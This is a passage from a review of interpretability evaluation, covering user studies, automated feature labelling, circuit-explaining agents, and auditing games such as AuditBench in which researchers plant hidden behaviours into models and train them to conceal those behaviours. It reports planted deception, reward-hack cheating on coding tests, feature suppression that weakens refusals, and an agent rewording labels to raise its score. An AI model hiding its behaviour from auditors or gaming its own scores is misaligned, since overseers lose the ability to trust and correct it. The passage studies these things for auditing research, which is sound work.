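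The direction in which people move the slider also affects how strong the evidence is. Seven participants turned down features they suspected. If that corrects the answer, the feature contributed to the mistake. Two turned up features for the right answer, such as "banana". This is weaker evidence because it could correct the answer whatever caused the mistake. The tool ranked features by their contribution to the wrong answer, which the researchers think may have encouraged people to turn features down.

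Participants disagreed about what a successful test showed. One said that removing the text feature and getting the right answer proved the hypothesis, while another would say only that the slider and the output were correlated. The second was too cautious, because changing only that feature shows that it affects the answer for that picture. But "proof" is too strong if the hypothesis is that the model generally relies on text rather than the object. The feature might respond to more than its label suggests, and might not cause the same mistake in other pictures.

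Before they had the slider, two people said they strongly trusted the explanations because the explanations seemed plausible. After using it, six based their trust on how the model responded to their changes. This is a better reason for trust, but practice may explain some of the shift, since everyone used the slider second.

Seven participants named at least one risk. Three worried that changing one feature would affect others, and two worried that large changes would make the model worse overall. Three pointed out that correcting one picture doesn't show that the correction will work elsewhere. The only participant with experience of steering wanted to see the same change work on different datasets. Another suggested a score that would measure how much a local fix harmed the model's performance elsewhere.

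Only one person knew that the slider scaled the feature's activation. Most of the others thought it adjusted the model's weights or trained the model further. A loan officer with the same misunderstanding might believe she had permanently corrected the model when she had changed only a single run.

Both faults were also easy to guess from the pictures, and the tool displayed the right answers. One participant asked for a problem that people couldn't work out on their own. Participants could have tested their suspicions about these two faults without looking inside the model, by covering the text or swapping the person in the picture. The study had no group that worked this way, so it can't show that looking inside CLIP told people anything extra.

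### What users ask for

Users faced with thousands of features need somewhere to start. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) watched five doctoral students who worked on interpretability or explainability use a feature browser called SAEfarer. The students had 30 minutes to explore a model that sorted news articles by topic, using an autoencoder with 6,144 features. They could pick a kind of mistake, such as science articles that the model had classed as business, and rank the features by how often that mistake occurred when each feature was active. The students found these rankings helpful.

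But such a ranking could lead the auditor who has no suspicion away from the fault in the loan model. To rank features by the model's mistakes, he would need a record of the right answers. The lender's record consists of past officers' decisions, so a refusal that copied their discrimination would count as correct.

Users also want to test their hunches. A participant in the 2020 study found it hard to judge what the tool showed without a hypothesis, and wanted the tool to follow up when they formed an opinion. SAEfarer lets people type in text to see whether a feature responds. But if they paste in a snippet from the browser, the feature may respond differently, because words outside the snippet can affect it. Kerrigan and colleagues concluded that users need better ways to check their understanding.

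*ConceptViz* (2025) describes a useful check of this kind. A user looking into superheroes found a second feature close to the first, and tests showed that it responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not to traditional heroes such as Hercules. Such tests help to correct a feature's name, but they don't show whether the feature influences a particular decision. SAEfarer's rankings don't show this either.

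People also want to move easily between levels of detail. All ten participants in the weight-of-evidence study switched between single inputs and groups of related inputs, and they asked for a quicker way to do it. SAEfarer's users wanted to see whole articles, partly because they often couldn't tell from a snippet whether the model or the recorded topic was wrong. They also wanted to see which features were active together. These users wanted to choose when to see the details, so their requests are consistent with the apartment experiments, in which visible coefficients distracted people from an obvious mistake.

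Practitioners disagreed about which level of explanation was most useful. In the weight-of-evidence study, people with more machine-learning experience relied more on single inputs, while those who dealt with customers used groups of inputs more often. Some experienced participants were wary of anything that looked automated, including the groups, though the researchers had made these by hand. In the steering study, seven of the eight participants valued the example images, but four found the written labels confusing.

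Practitioners also differed over whether they would use such tools at work. Some experienced participants in the weight-of-evidence study already had their own ways of checking models and thought the tool would be more useful for explaining predictions to others. Participants in the *Gamut* study asked to use the tool in their own work. One student who tried SAEfarer liked it but thought the quality of the autoencoder would limit what anyone could do with it.

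A user's enthusiasm for a finding is a poor guide to whether it is true. *PatchLens* (2026) describes a workshop that taught non-experts to use the logit lens, a technique that shows which word a language model would predict at each layer. Nine out of ten found signs of something potentially interesting in their own prompts, but one was unsure how to draw firm conclusions from them. Several said they trusted the technique because of their contact with the workshop's facilitators, not because of its output.

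We don't know how many of those nine leads were real. We also don't know whether the SAEfarer users were right about what they noticed in their half hour, because the researchers collected opinions and didn't score the findings. Researchers who watch people work can see how they misread a chart or what they do when they get stuck, but can judge their conclusions only if they know the right answer. Kaur and colleagues knew it in their 2020 study because they had added the 38-year-olds to the data themselves.

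## Benchmarks of automated explanation without a human guide

Researchers don't choose the features that a sparse autoencoder finds, so they have no list of correct names to check explanations against. One set of autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, has 131,000 features per layer, so researchers have automated both naming the features and scoring the names.

### Naming a feature and marking the name

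*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes the pipeline behind Delphi, a widely used open-source library. The pipeline first runs the model over ten million tokens (words and word fragments) of web text and records where each feature is active. In that text, 15% of the 131,000 features were never active, so the pipeline had nothing to label them from. The figure fell to 1% with text closer to the autoencoder's training data. Whoever picks the text therefore also decides which features can get a label. An auditor who ran the loan model over ordinary web pages might never see the features that respond only to loan files.

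Next, a language model reads 40 short snippets in which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked, and writes a brief description of what they share. Describing a million features this way costs about $200.

A second language model then scores the label by using it to predict where the feature activates. In the detection test, the model gets the label and five snippets and picks the snippets that activate the feature. Given the label "American football positions, specifically the tight end", it should accept a sentence about the player Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In the fuzzing test, some tokens in each snippet are highlighted, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues usually score a label on 100 active and 100 inactive snippets, so random guessing would get about half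 right.

A label can score well on one test and badly on the other. The label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 90% on fuzzing but 43% on detection, because it describes the right words but not where the feature responds to them. Human ratings of how well 81 labels fitted the text had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

The choice of snippets also changes the label. One feature responds to "buffer", "buff" and Buffy the vampire slayer. The language model missed the last two when it saw only the snippets with the strongest activity, and its label scored 74% on detection. A label based on a random sample of active snippets included them and scored 93%. But for a feature about food and leftovers, the random sample produced a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 54%, while the label from the strongest snippets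 scored 89%.

The inactive snippets may be a bigger problem. Most features are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so a random inactive snippet is usually about something else, and even a loose label is enough to rule it out. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) cites a published set of labels in which "plural nouns" describes 101 different features, and proposes testing whether a label distinguishes its feature from the most similar ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a related check, choosing inactive snippets in which a similar feature is active. It also has two language models grade each other's labels.

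In the loan model, the explanations "inner-city addresses" and "neighbourhoods with a large minority population" would probably score about the same against random text. To separate them, the test has to include applications from inner-city areas with few minority residents. The auditor who suspects discrimination would think to include these, but an automatic pipeline that picks similar features might leave them out.

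Another check is to write new text that fits the label and see whether the feature responds. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports eight features with label scores above 0.9 that didn't respond to any such text, although the way the test passages began may explain three of these. Some other features, with label scores of 0.6 or less, responded reliably to new text and seemed easy to interpret.

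People can use labels to predict whether a feature will be active on a passage. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts did this, and their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages, with three misses and no false alarms. But the researchers had drawn the 30 features from the 60 with the best automatic scores, so the result is weak evidence of how well an average label works.

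### Human experts against an agent

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe checking Delphi's labels by hand for the first 50 features in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a smaller relative of the model above. They wanted each label to cover most of the feature's activity, take no more than two short sentences, survive attempts to break it, have clear boundaries and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen labels (38%) failed on at least one count:

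- seven were too broad or too narrow
- seven described the text that activates the feature when its main role seemed to be predicting the next word
- three were unclear or too long, including one that took 89 words to say what a person said in 14
- two were factually wrong

This is a demanding standard, and the two researchers judged the labels themselves. Only two labels in 50 were plainly false. But the seven that missed a feature's role in the output could mislead an auditor just as badly, because she wants to know what the model does with an application.

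They then built an agent that could do most of what a human researcher does. It could examine weak activity as well as strong, write sentences that should or shouldn't activate the feature, change one element at a time, try to disprove its own hypothesis and steer the model. It did better on some of the features that Delphi had got wrong. For example, Delphi had attributed one feature's activity to the word "on", but the agent found that the feature responded to nouns about television.

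On average, though, the agent didn't beat Delphi. Human experts in interpretability, who could test their own text and steer the model on Neuronpedia, a website for studying features, scored lower than both. These are the average scores on 27 features:

| Who wrote the label | Features won | Average | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 13 | 84% | 85% | 79% | 88% |
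| Agent | 13 | 82% | 81% | 77% | 88% |
| Human experts | 1 | 68% | 58% | 59% | 86% |

The humans averaged 68%, well behind the agent at 82% and Delphi at 84%. The post's summary compares those two averages with a human score of 58%, which is for detection alone.

The scoring probably put the human experts at a disadvantage. For one feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The human label also covered "thus far" and "to date", but scored 59%. Adding true cases to a label shouldn't lower its score much if the marker applies it correctly. For another feature, the human label scored about 30%, well below the 50% that guessing would get, so either the marker systematically misread the label or the label described nearly the opposite of the feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne say this label did well when they tested it by hand.

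The scores in the embedding column also suggest that the marking is the problem. They measure how similar a label is in meaning to active and inactive snippets, without using a language model to apply the label, and human labels scored almost as well as machine ones. The measure is crude and agreed only weakly with people's ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues, but that study also found that human labels scored about as well as machine ones. The experts in the later test were writing for the five criteria, not for the score. Claude Haiku 4.5 also wrote all the machine labels and did the marking, so it may have been better at applying labels written in its own style.

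Parkhamchuk and Payne take the humans' low scores as weak evidence that the features themselves set a limit, because many of them can't be described in one sentence. But they also think the scorer penalises better labels, and if it does, the human scores aren't much evidence about the features. Their stronger evidence is that the best score anyone achieved fell from about 92% for features that respond mostly to one token to 77% for the most diffuse ones, though each of those groups had only five features.

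The score also shaped the agent's behaviour. In one case the agent reworded a label 45 times for a gain of two percentage points, without running any new experiments. It rarely used steering, the tool for finding effects on output, because steering didn't raise its score. A simple script beat both Delphi and the agent by trying several ways of writing a label and keeping the highest-scoring one. Paulo and colleagues had already proposed scoring effects on output by turning the feature up and testing whether the label fits the text the model then writes. An agent working towards that score might have investigated differently.

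The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. Labelling the 10,000 features in the earlier loan model calculation would therefore cost between $3,900 and $17,000. It would make more sense to run the cheap pipeline on every feature and run the experiments only on those that an auditor or a statistical test has picked out.

### Circuits with and without an answer key

One way to evaluate an agent's explanations of a circuit's components is to compare them with explanations that human researchers have published. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent to be evaluated this way, then showed why matching the published explanations proves little.

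For each of six published circuits, the researchers gave the agent the task, 20 example prompts and a list of the circuit's components. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, examined one component at a time. It proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments to test them and revised them, usually over four or five rounds. A one-shot version of the system got a fixed set of experimental results and had to answer at once. Another language model, GPT-5, then matched the explanations to the published ones. Both versions came reasonably close to the published explanations and did about equally well.

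Some of the published explanations were doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one component of Pythia-160M, a small model, as attending to the previous word. In 150 ordinary texts, the component gave the previous word the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this would have lost marks for disagreeing with the published description.

The agent may also have been able to give some of the answers without running experiments. One of the six tasks is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit for this task in GPT-2, an early language model, is famous among interpretability researchers. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about this circuit without letting it run any experiments, and Claude listed the components and their roles from memory. GPT-5, which graded the answers, also showed signs of having memorized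 them. For other circuits, Claude could guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone.

To test how much the experiments mattered, the researchers mixed the results with randomly shuffled ones. Performance changed little until the shuffled results made up more than about 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. Both versions therefore relied on the evidence, but the test can't show whether they coped with moderate noise by remembering the answer or by inferring it from the unshuffled results.

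Haklay and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no human explanation. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They used this to score how well each system grouped the components of five circuits. The human experts' groups scored higher than either system's average on four circuits, and about the same as the one-shot version's average on the fifth. By this measure, the systems were further behind the experts than they were in the comparison of written explanations.

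Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used neural networks compiled from short programs, so they could read each component's role from the original program. One program, for example, calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". After compilation, further training made the networks' weights more natural while keeping each component's job the same. The resulting set had 84 circuits with 163 components. The researchers left out the famous GPT-2 task because an agent might remember it.

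Their agent received the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. It had to assign each component one of five roles, describe what the component did and work out the overall task. It observed a component, formed a hypothesis and wrote code to test it, with up to three hypotheses per component. These are the results with four language models:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
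|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components given the right role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Giving every component the most common role would score 44%, so the top row is less impressive than it looks. On the description scale, 0.5 means partly correct. The three stronger models usually formed hypotheses that followed from their observations, and more often went wrong when testing those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests but often couldn't get its code to run.

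An agent may be able to identify a circuit's task without looking inside the model. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without their step-by-step procedure, and it identified as many tasks as their own agent did. But it changed the model's internals to test its explanation in only 15 cases, and in four it worked from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. The benchmark would be more informative about how much access to the model is needed if another agent had tried every task with the examples alone.

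High scores on these small models didn't carry over to a natural one. Khan and colleagues also tested the agents on a circuit of ten components that Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, uses to add three numbers. Claude described eight components correctly and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini, which had identified the most tasks on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for a cause of it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but an auditor shouldn't choose an agent on its benchmark score alone.

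### Known and unknown concepts

In all these tests, someone had already chosen the feature or circuit. The auditor with no suspicion about the loan model needs help earlier, in deciding where to look. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that autoencoders are good for this but worse at detecting or changing a concept the user can already name.

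Two large comparisons tested autoencoders on known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on an autoencoder's features did no better than probes trained directly on the activations, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods, including a probe and just asking a language model, detected them better than an autoencoder did. Prompting a model to talk about a concept also worked better than turning up a feature. Peng and colleagues suggest that autoencoders did worse at detection because their imperfect copy of the activations contains less information than the original.

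One main example of finding unknown concepts is a method for explaining what makes people click on headlines. It trains an autoencoder on numerical summaries of the headlines' meaning, picks the features that best predict clicks, and has a language model name them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, and people rated them as more helpful. The other main example is a language model that wrote a line ending in "grab it" and then rhymed it with "rabbit". A "rabbit" feature was active before the model began the second line, so it seemed to have planned the rhyme. Experiments that changed the model's internals confirmed this.

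Peng and colleagues' distinction fits these results, but they drew it after seeing them. The evidence on the positive side is also thinner. The same five researchers carried out the headline study, and they don't report any comparison with a simpler method for the rhyme. They have a good argument that unreliable features matter less in discovery, because researchers can test and discard a bad suggestion, whereas an unreliable detector keeps making mistakes for as long as someone uses it. They are slightly more cautious in the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They dropped "Not to Act on Known Concepts" from the title and no longer claim that their distinction "cleanly" separates the good results from the bad.

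The headline method's autoencoder works on the text itself, so the method doesn't open the model under study. The auditor with no suspicion could therefore apply it to the loan applications and the model's decisions with only black-box access. He might find that applications mentioning certain districts tend to be refused, and could then test this by changing the addresses. Discovering unknown concepts with an autoencoder is therefore not in itself an argument for access to a model's internals. The rhyme example is a better argument for access, because the finished couplet wouldn't have shown when the model chose the word.

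### What the probe comparisons test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, ran a comparison that they expected to suit autoencoders. They wanted to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). They trained classifiers on about 4,000 examples and tested them on about 3,900 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that the classifiers hadn't seen. To make the task harder, they turned some harmful-looking prompts into harmless ones, for example by asking only for synonyms.

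The ordinary probe was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar prompts. The best single feature did worse, and classifiers using several features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but less good on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected classifiers limited to a few meaningful features to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, because a probe can pick up any quirk of its training data and they thought these classifiers would pick up fewer.

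The autoencoder did help the team discover, without looking for it, that the harmful and harmless prompts in the training data differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the probe. They think they would probably have found the differences without the autoencoder, given more time.

After this and other disappointing results, the team gave autoencoder research a lower priority, though they still considered autoencoders useful for exploratory debugging. Neel Nanda, a co-author, said people had hoped autoencoders would find unexpected concepts, represent each one crisply and break down the activations completely. He thought the first hope was still promising and that the team had tested the other two.

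Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disagreed about what they had tested. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts, which needn't be true however good the features are. Even a perfect autoencoder, he argued, might not produce a classifier that copes better with unfamiliar prompts. He would rather test a classifier after a person has chosen which features it may use, based on her understanding of them. He also doesn't count a probe as interpretability if people use it only to classify, so when a probe performs best, he concludes that the task didn't need interpretability.

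Nanda replied that his view rested on many results, not just this one. People care about detecting harmful intent, and he thought the size of the gap suggested that the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts.

Marks has the stronger argument on the narrow point. "Harmful intent" may be a mixture of many things the model represents separately, and a probe can combine them all while a classifier with five features can't. The DeepMind team accept that this is possible. But Nanda's practical point still holds that someone with labelled examples who wants to catch harmful requests should train a probe, regardless of why it works.

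They also disagreed about where interpretability is most useful. Marks put only about 35% of its expected value in discovering problems that nobody anticipated. He saw more value in cases where people know the problem but have no data that isolates it. His example was a model that guesses people's professions from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender. He and his colleagues had a person pick out and remove the features related to gender, without using gender labels.

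This case doesn't fit neatly into Peng and colleagues' distinction, because the user knows the concept but can't train a probe for it. The auditor who suspects the lender is in the same position if the lender holds no data on ethnicity. She would not have labelled examples like the 4,000 that helped DeepMind's probe win. She could still look through the named features for ones about neighbourhoods, switch them off and see which decisions change.

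But Marks's example is weaker than it first seemed, because researchers have since found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. He agrees that the task is easier than he had thought, but still believes the approach could work on harder ones. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise much in practice, because people could put the same effort into creating the missing data. The lender's equivalent of deleting gendered words would be to delete the postcode, but the model could then use length of tenancy instead.

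### An agent that also looks for the feature

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, try to automate the search for features as well as their explanation. A user of their system, InterpAgent, can ask in plain language for features related to Spanish, for example. One agent, FeatureFinder, looks for features that are more active on Spanish prompts than on others. A second, FeatureExplainer, writes a label, tests it on new prompts and revises it.

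FeatureExplainer revises a feature's label up to four times. The researchers ranked the original and revised labels on seven measures. A revised label came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers describe this as a consistent improvement over the original labels.

But if all five labels were equally good, one of the four revised ones would come first 80% of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are about what chance would produce, and Claude's are based on only 60 features. With GPT-4o mini, the original label came first more often than the label from any single round of revision. Writing five labels and keeping the best may still be worthwhile, as it was for the script that beat Delphi, but these figures don't show that the experiments improved the labels. This result is consistent with the other two comparisons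 of agents with one-shot systems.

FeatureFinder, the more original part, runs groups of prompts through the model and tests whether each feature is more active in one group than in the rest. It corrects for the number of features tested, discards small differences and has a language model screen what is left, leaving between 0.2% and 4% of the candidates. The surviving features were more active on the right kind of prompt for five language families, computer code, mathematics and harmful content. This is a modest check, since FeatureFinder had selected them for that property. It also recovered individual units that other researchers had identified by hand in a network built to be easier to interpret.

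In a safety-auditing trial, the user asked FeatureFinder for a feature related to hazardous content and mentioned explosives. Strongly suppressing the feature it proposed made the model less likely to refuse a dangerous request. The model still refused an unrelated illegal request and answered harmless ones normally. This is causal evidence that the feature contributed to the refusal, though the researchers show it for only one dangerous prompt.

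The user had to know that explosives were worth asking about, and FeatureFinder needs prompts already sorted into groups. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando leave searching without such groups to future work. The auditor who suspects the lender already has her matched applications. Her colleague would do best to choose refused and approved applicants with similar finances and job histories, so that income and debt don't dominate the results. He needs a view of what should decide a loan to do that, even if he suspects nothing about ethnicity.

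## Auditing games with planted behaviours

FeatureFinder's user had to tell it what to look for, which auditors often can't do. Researchers have designed a test for this situation, called an auditing game, in which one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model and an auditor who doesn't know what it is tries to find it. In the loan example, researchers could take a model that lends fairly, train it to mark down applicants from certain districts, and give it to an auditor without mentioning postcodes or ethnicity.

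The researchers planted the behaviour, so they know the right answer and can grade the auditor's report. They can also measure a tool's uplift, which is how much more often the same auditor succeeds with the tool than without it.

It is hard to test several tools with the same human auditor, because someone who knows the answer can't play again. Auditors also differ so much in skill that a fair comparison needs many of them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier game, three of four human teams found a model's hidden aim of exploiting flaws in its own training rewards. Four teams are too few to show which tools helped. Most recent games use investigator agents, because an agent can start afresh as often as researchers are willing to pay for.

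### Anthropic's three agents

In July 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published results for three auditing agents. The first, an investigator, played the same game as the human teams. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden aim in 13% of runs, and its main weakness was that it tended to fix on an early hypothesis.

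Anthropic then ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success 43% of the time, so the improvement needn't mean that agents reason better together. Pooling lets the search start from several guesses, one of which may be right.

Anthropic says the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning the game. But the game involved one hidden aim in one model, and the team had used the same game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on a new one.

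The second agent writes a test for a behaviour that the user names. In 88% of runs, its test separated models that had the behaviour from models that didn't. Most failures involved subtle or rare behaviours. The third agent starts without a named behaviour and holds hundreds of conversations with the model in parallel. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by producing many possibly worrying transcripts, which a person then had to review.

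These percentages come from different tasks, so we can't use them to rank the agents, but they do suggest which agent would suit which auditor. The auditor who suspects postcodes could name them and get a working test. Her colleague would need the third agent and would spend his time reading transcripts, much as he had to read flagged features in the earlier calculation.

### How AuditBench works

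Sheshadri and colleagues wanted to compare tools on more than one fault, so they trained 56 models with 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in certain situations. One of the latter is a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

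Every model started as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model behaved that way.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before any further training, the models trained on conversations confessed to their planted behaviour on about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents on about 51%. The team therefore trained the models not to confess, using two methods. One had the models imitate answers that revealed nothing. A stronger method also used their earlier confessions as examples of what to avoid, and reduced confessions to about 1% or 2%. Combining the two ways of teaching a behaviour with the two ways of hiding it gives four versions of each of the 14 behaviours.

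The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it also had one of twelve tools. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model checked whether any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, for 896 runs per tool.

The scoring is generous, because an agent gets full marks for listing the right behaviour among nine wrong ones. An auditor who brought the lender ten accusations, nine of them false, would struggle to have the true one taken seriously. The agent also knows that the model has a planted behaviour, because its instructions tell it to find one, while the loan auditor with no suspicion doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

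### What the tools added

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Black-box sampling tools, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same tools, with a second model writing varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The sampling tools get the model to produce text in ways that an ordinary chat doesn't. They didn't help when the agent had to write its own prompts. The three best tools in the comparison used the same techniques, but had a second language model write a varied batch of prompts, run them all and return the results. The agent could give this second model a hint about what to try. Both versions had the same depth of access, so the improvement of about 17 to 23 percentage points came from organising the search better.

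Most of that improvement was on the models trained on documents. The best tool, which has a model continue a piece of text outside the chat format, found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with the weaker concealment training and 82.6% on those with the stronger. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the tool matches the format in which the document-trained models learned. Those models may simply be reproducing something like the documents that describe them, whereas a lender's model has not been trained on descriptions of its own bias.

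White-box tools had smaller effects, which depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The five tools were two kinds of activation steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Up 6.7 points, from 40.2% to 46.9% |
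| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

Over all 56 models, these effects cancel out almost exactly, but honesty steering's very poor results lower the average. The published figures imply that the other four white-box tools raised success by about three points on average. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering did best, while autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

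Three points is a small gain for full access to a model's internals. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with chat alone, and the best tool added only 2.1 points.

### From 1 run in 16 to 8

Some large effects on particular behaviours don't show up in the averages. For example, one planted behaviour is scepticism towards AI regulation, which the model expresses when the conversation turns to specific laws. On a version trained on documents, with the weaker concealment training, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder.

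The tool ran the model on 50 general-purpose prompts and collected the 50 most active features at each token. A language model then discarded the tokens where the features had no common theme. The remaining features included ones about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems. These led the agent to ask the model about AI policy until it noticed that the model objected to rules for AI in particular.

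This is how an autoencoder is supposed to help someone who doesn't yet suspect a particular behaviour. The agent used it to look inside the model and find a topic to investigate, then explored that topic through ordinary conversation, where the model's behaviour confirmed the hypothesis.

But the agent didn't need an autoencoder for this. It succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. The model was also one of the twelve used to develop and adjust the tools, so they may do less well on an unfamiliar one. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap of 1 against 8, because the features were so obviously relevant. The numbers alone are weaker evidence. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time in a single comparison, but AuditBench contains 672 pairings of a tool with a model, so a few could appear even if the tools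 did nothing. The case is an example of what can happen, and it may not be typical.

The agent rarely found the behaviour reserved for Anthropic researchers through chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another when it used a black-box tool that has the target model write the user's side of a conversation. The target model wrote messages from people who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent tried claiming various employers and compared the replies.

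The choice of inputs may explain why the white-box tools missed the planted behaviour. Most of them read the model's activations on general-purpose prompts, and if none of those prompts came from an Anthropic researcher, the relevant features may never have become active. An auditor with full access to the loan model would have the same problem if she ran it only on applications from districts it treats fairly.

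### Why useful evidence went unused

Before running the agent, Sheshadri and colleagues gave some tools a simpler test. They applied a tool to a model and asked a language model whether the output contained information about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

The agent didn't use its tools enough. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have had the model continue a text, the agent never did. The agent with the manual version of this tool succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the automatic version reliably exposed. It also used tools badly. One tool makes the model begin its reply with words the agent chooses, and the agent often chose words that the model would probably have used anyway.

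Other tools distracted the agent. It could read summaries of Petri's conversations with the model, many of which tested for dramatic behaviour such as sabotage. In runs where it read the summaries, the agent questioned the model only about a third as often as in runs with chat alone. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Petri helped with some behaviours. With Petri, the agent identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without it. But it identified models that care strongly about animal welfare in only 37 runs with Petri, compared with 60 without it. One of Vipera's expert testers had feared a similar effect on people.

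Honesty steering distracted the agent in a different way, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. On the models that were easiest to audit, Petri lowered success by 5 points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

The third cause was that the agent failed to understand evidence it already had. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only gives the expected answers to the tests. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model becomes more excitable as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described its rising enthusiasm explicitly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

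Sheshadri and colleagues explain this by saying that it is easy to check a hypothesis against evidence but hard to come up with the right one. This also casts doubt on the check in which a language model judged a tool's output, because that model already knew the hidden behaviour. It was in the position of the auditor who suspects postcodes and sees a feature about districts, while the agent was in her colleague's position. Part of the gap therefore exists because finding an answer is harder than recognising it, and a better-trained autoencoder won't remove that part.

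### Models that explain themselves and models that don't

A white-box tool can also seem more useful than it is, because the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues designed a game to separate what a tool reveals from what an auditor could learn by asking. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts about each case. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to give a confident explanation based on the wrong facts, and the rest learned no explanation.

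The game is a miniature of the loan model, which also turns a list of facts into a decision and can give misleading reasons. An agent saw ten decisions, worked out a rule and used it to predict 90 more. In most conditions it also got the output of one tool, or the explanation that the model gave when someone prompted it for one. These are the shares of the new decisions it predicted correctly:

| What the agent had besides ten decisions | Models with no explanation | Truthful models | Misleading models |
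|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Simple gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

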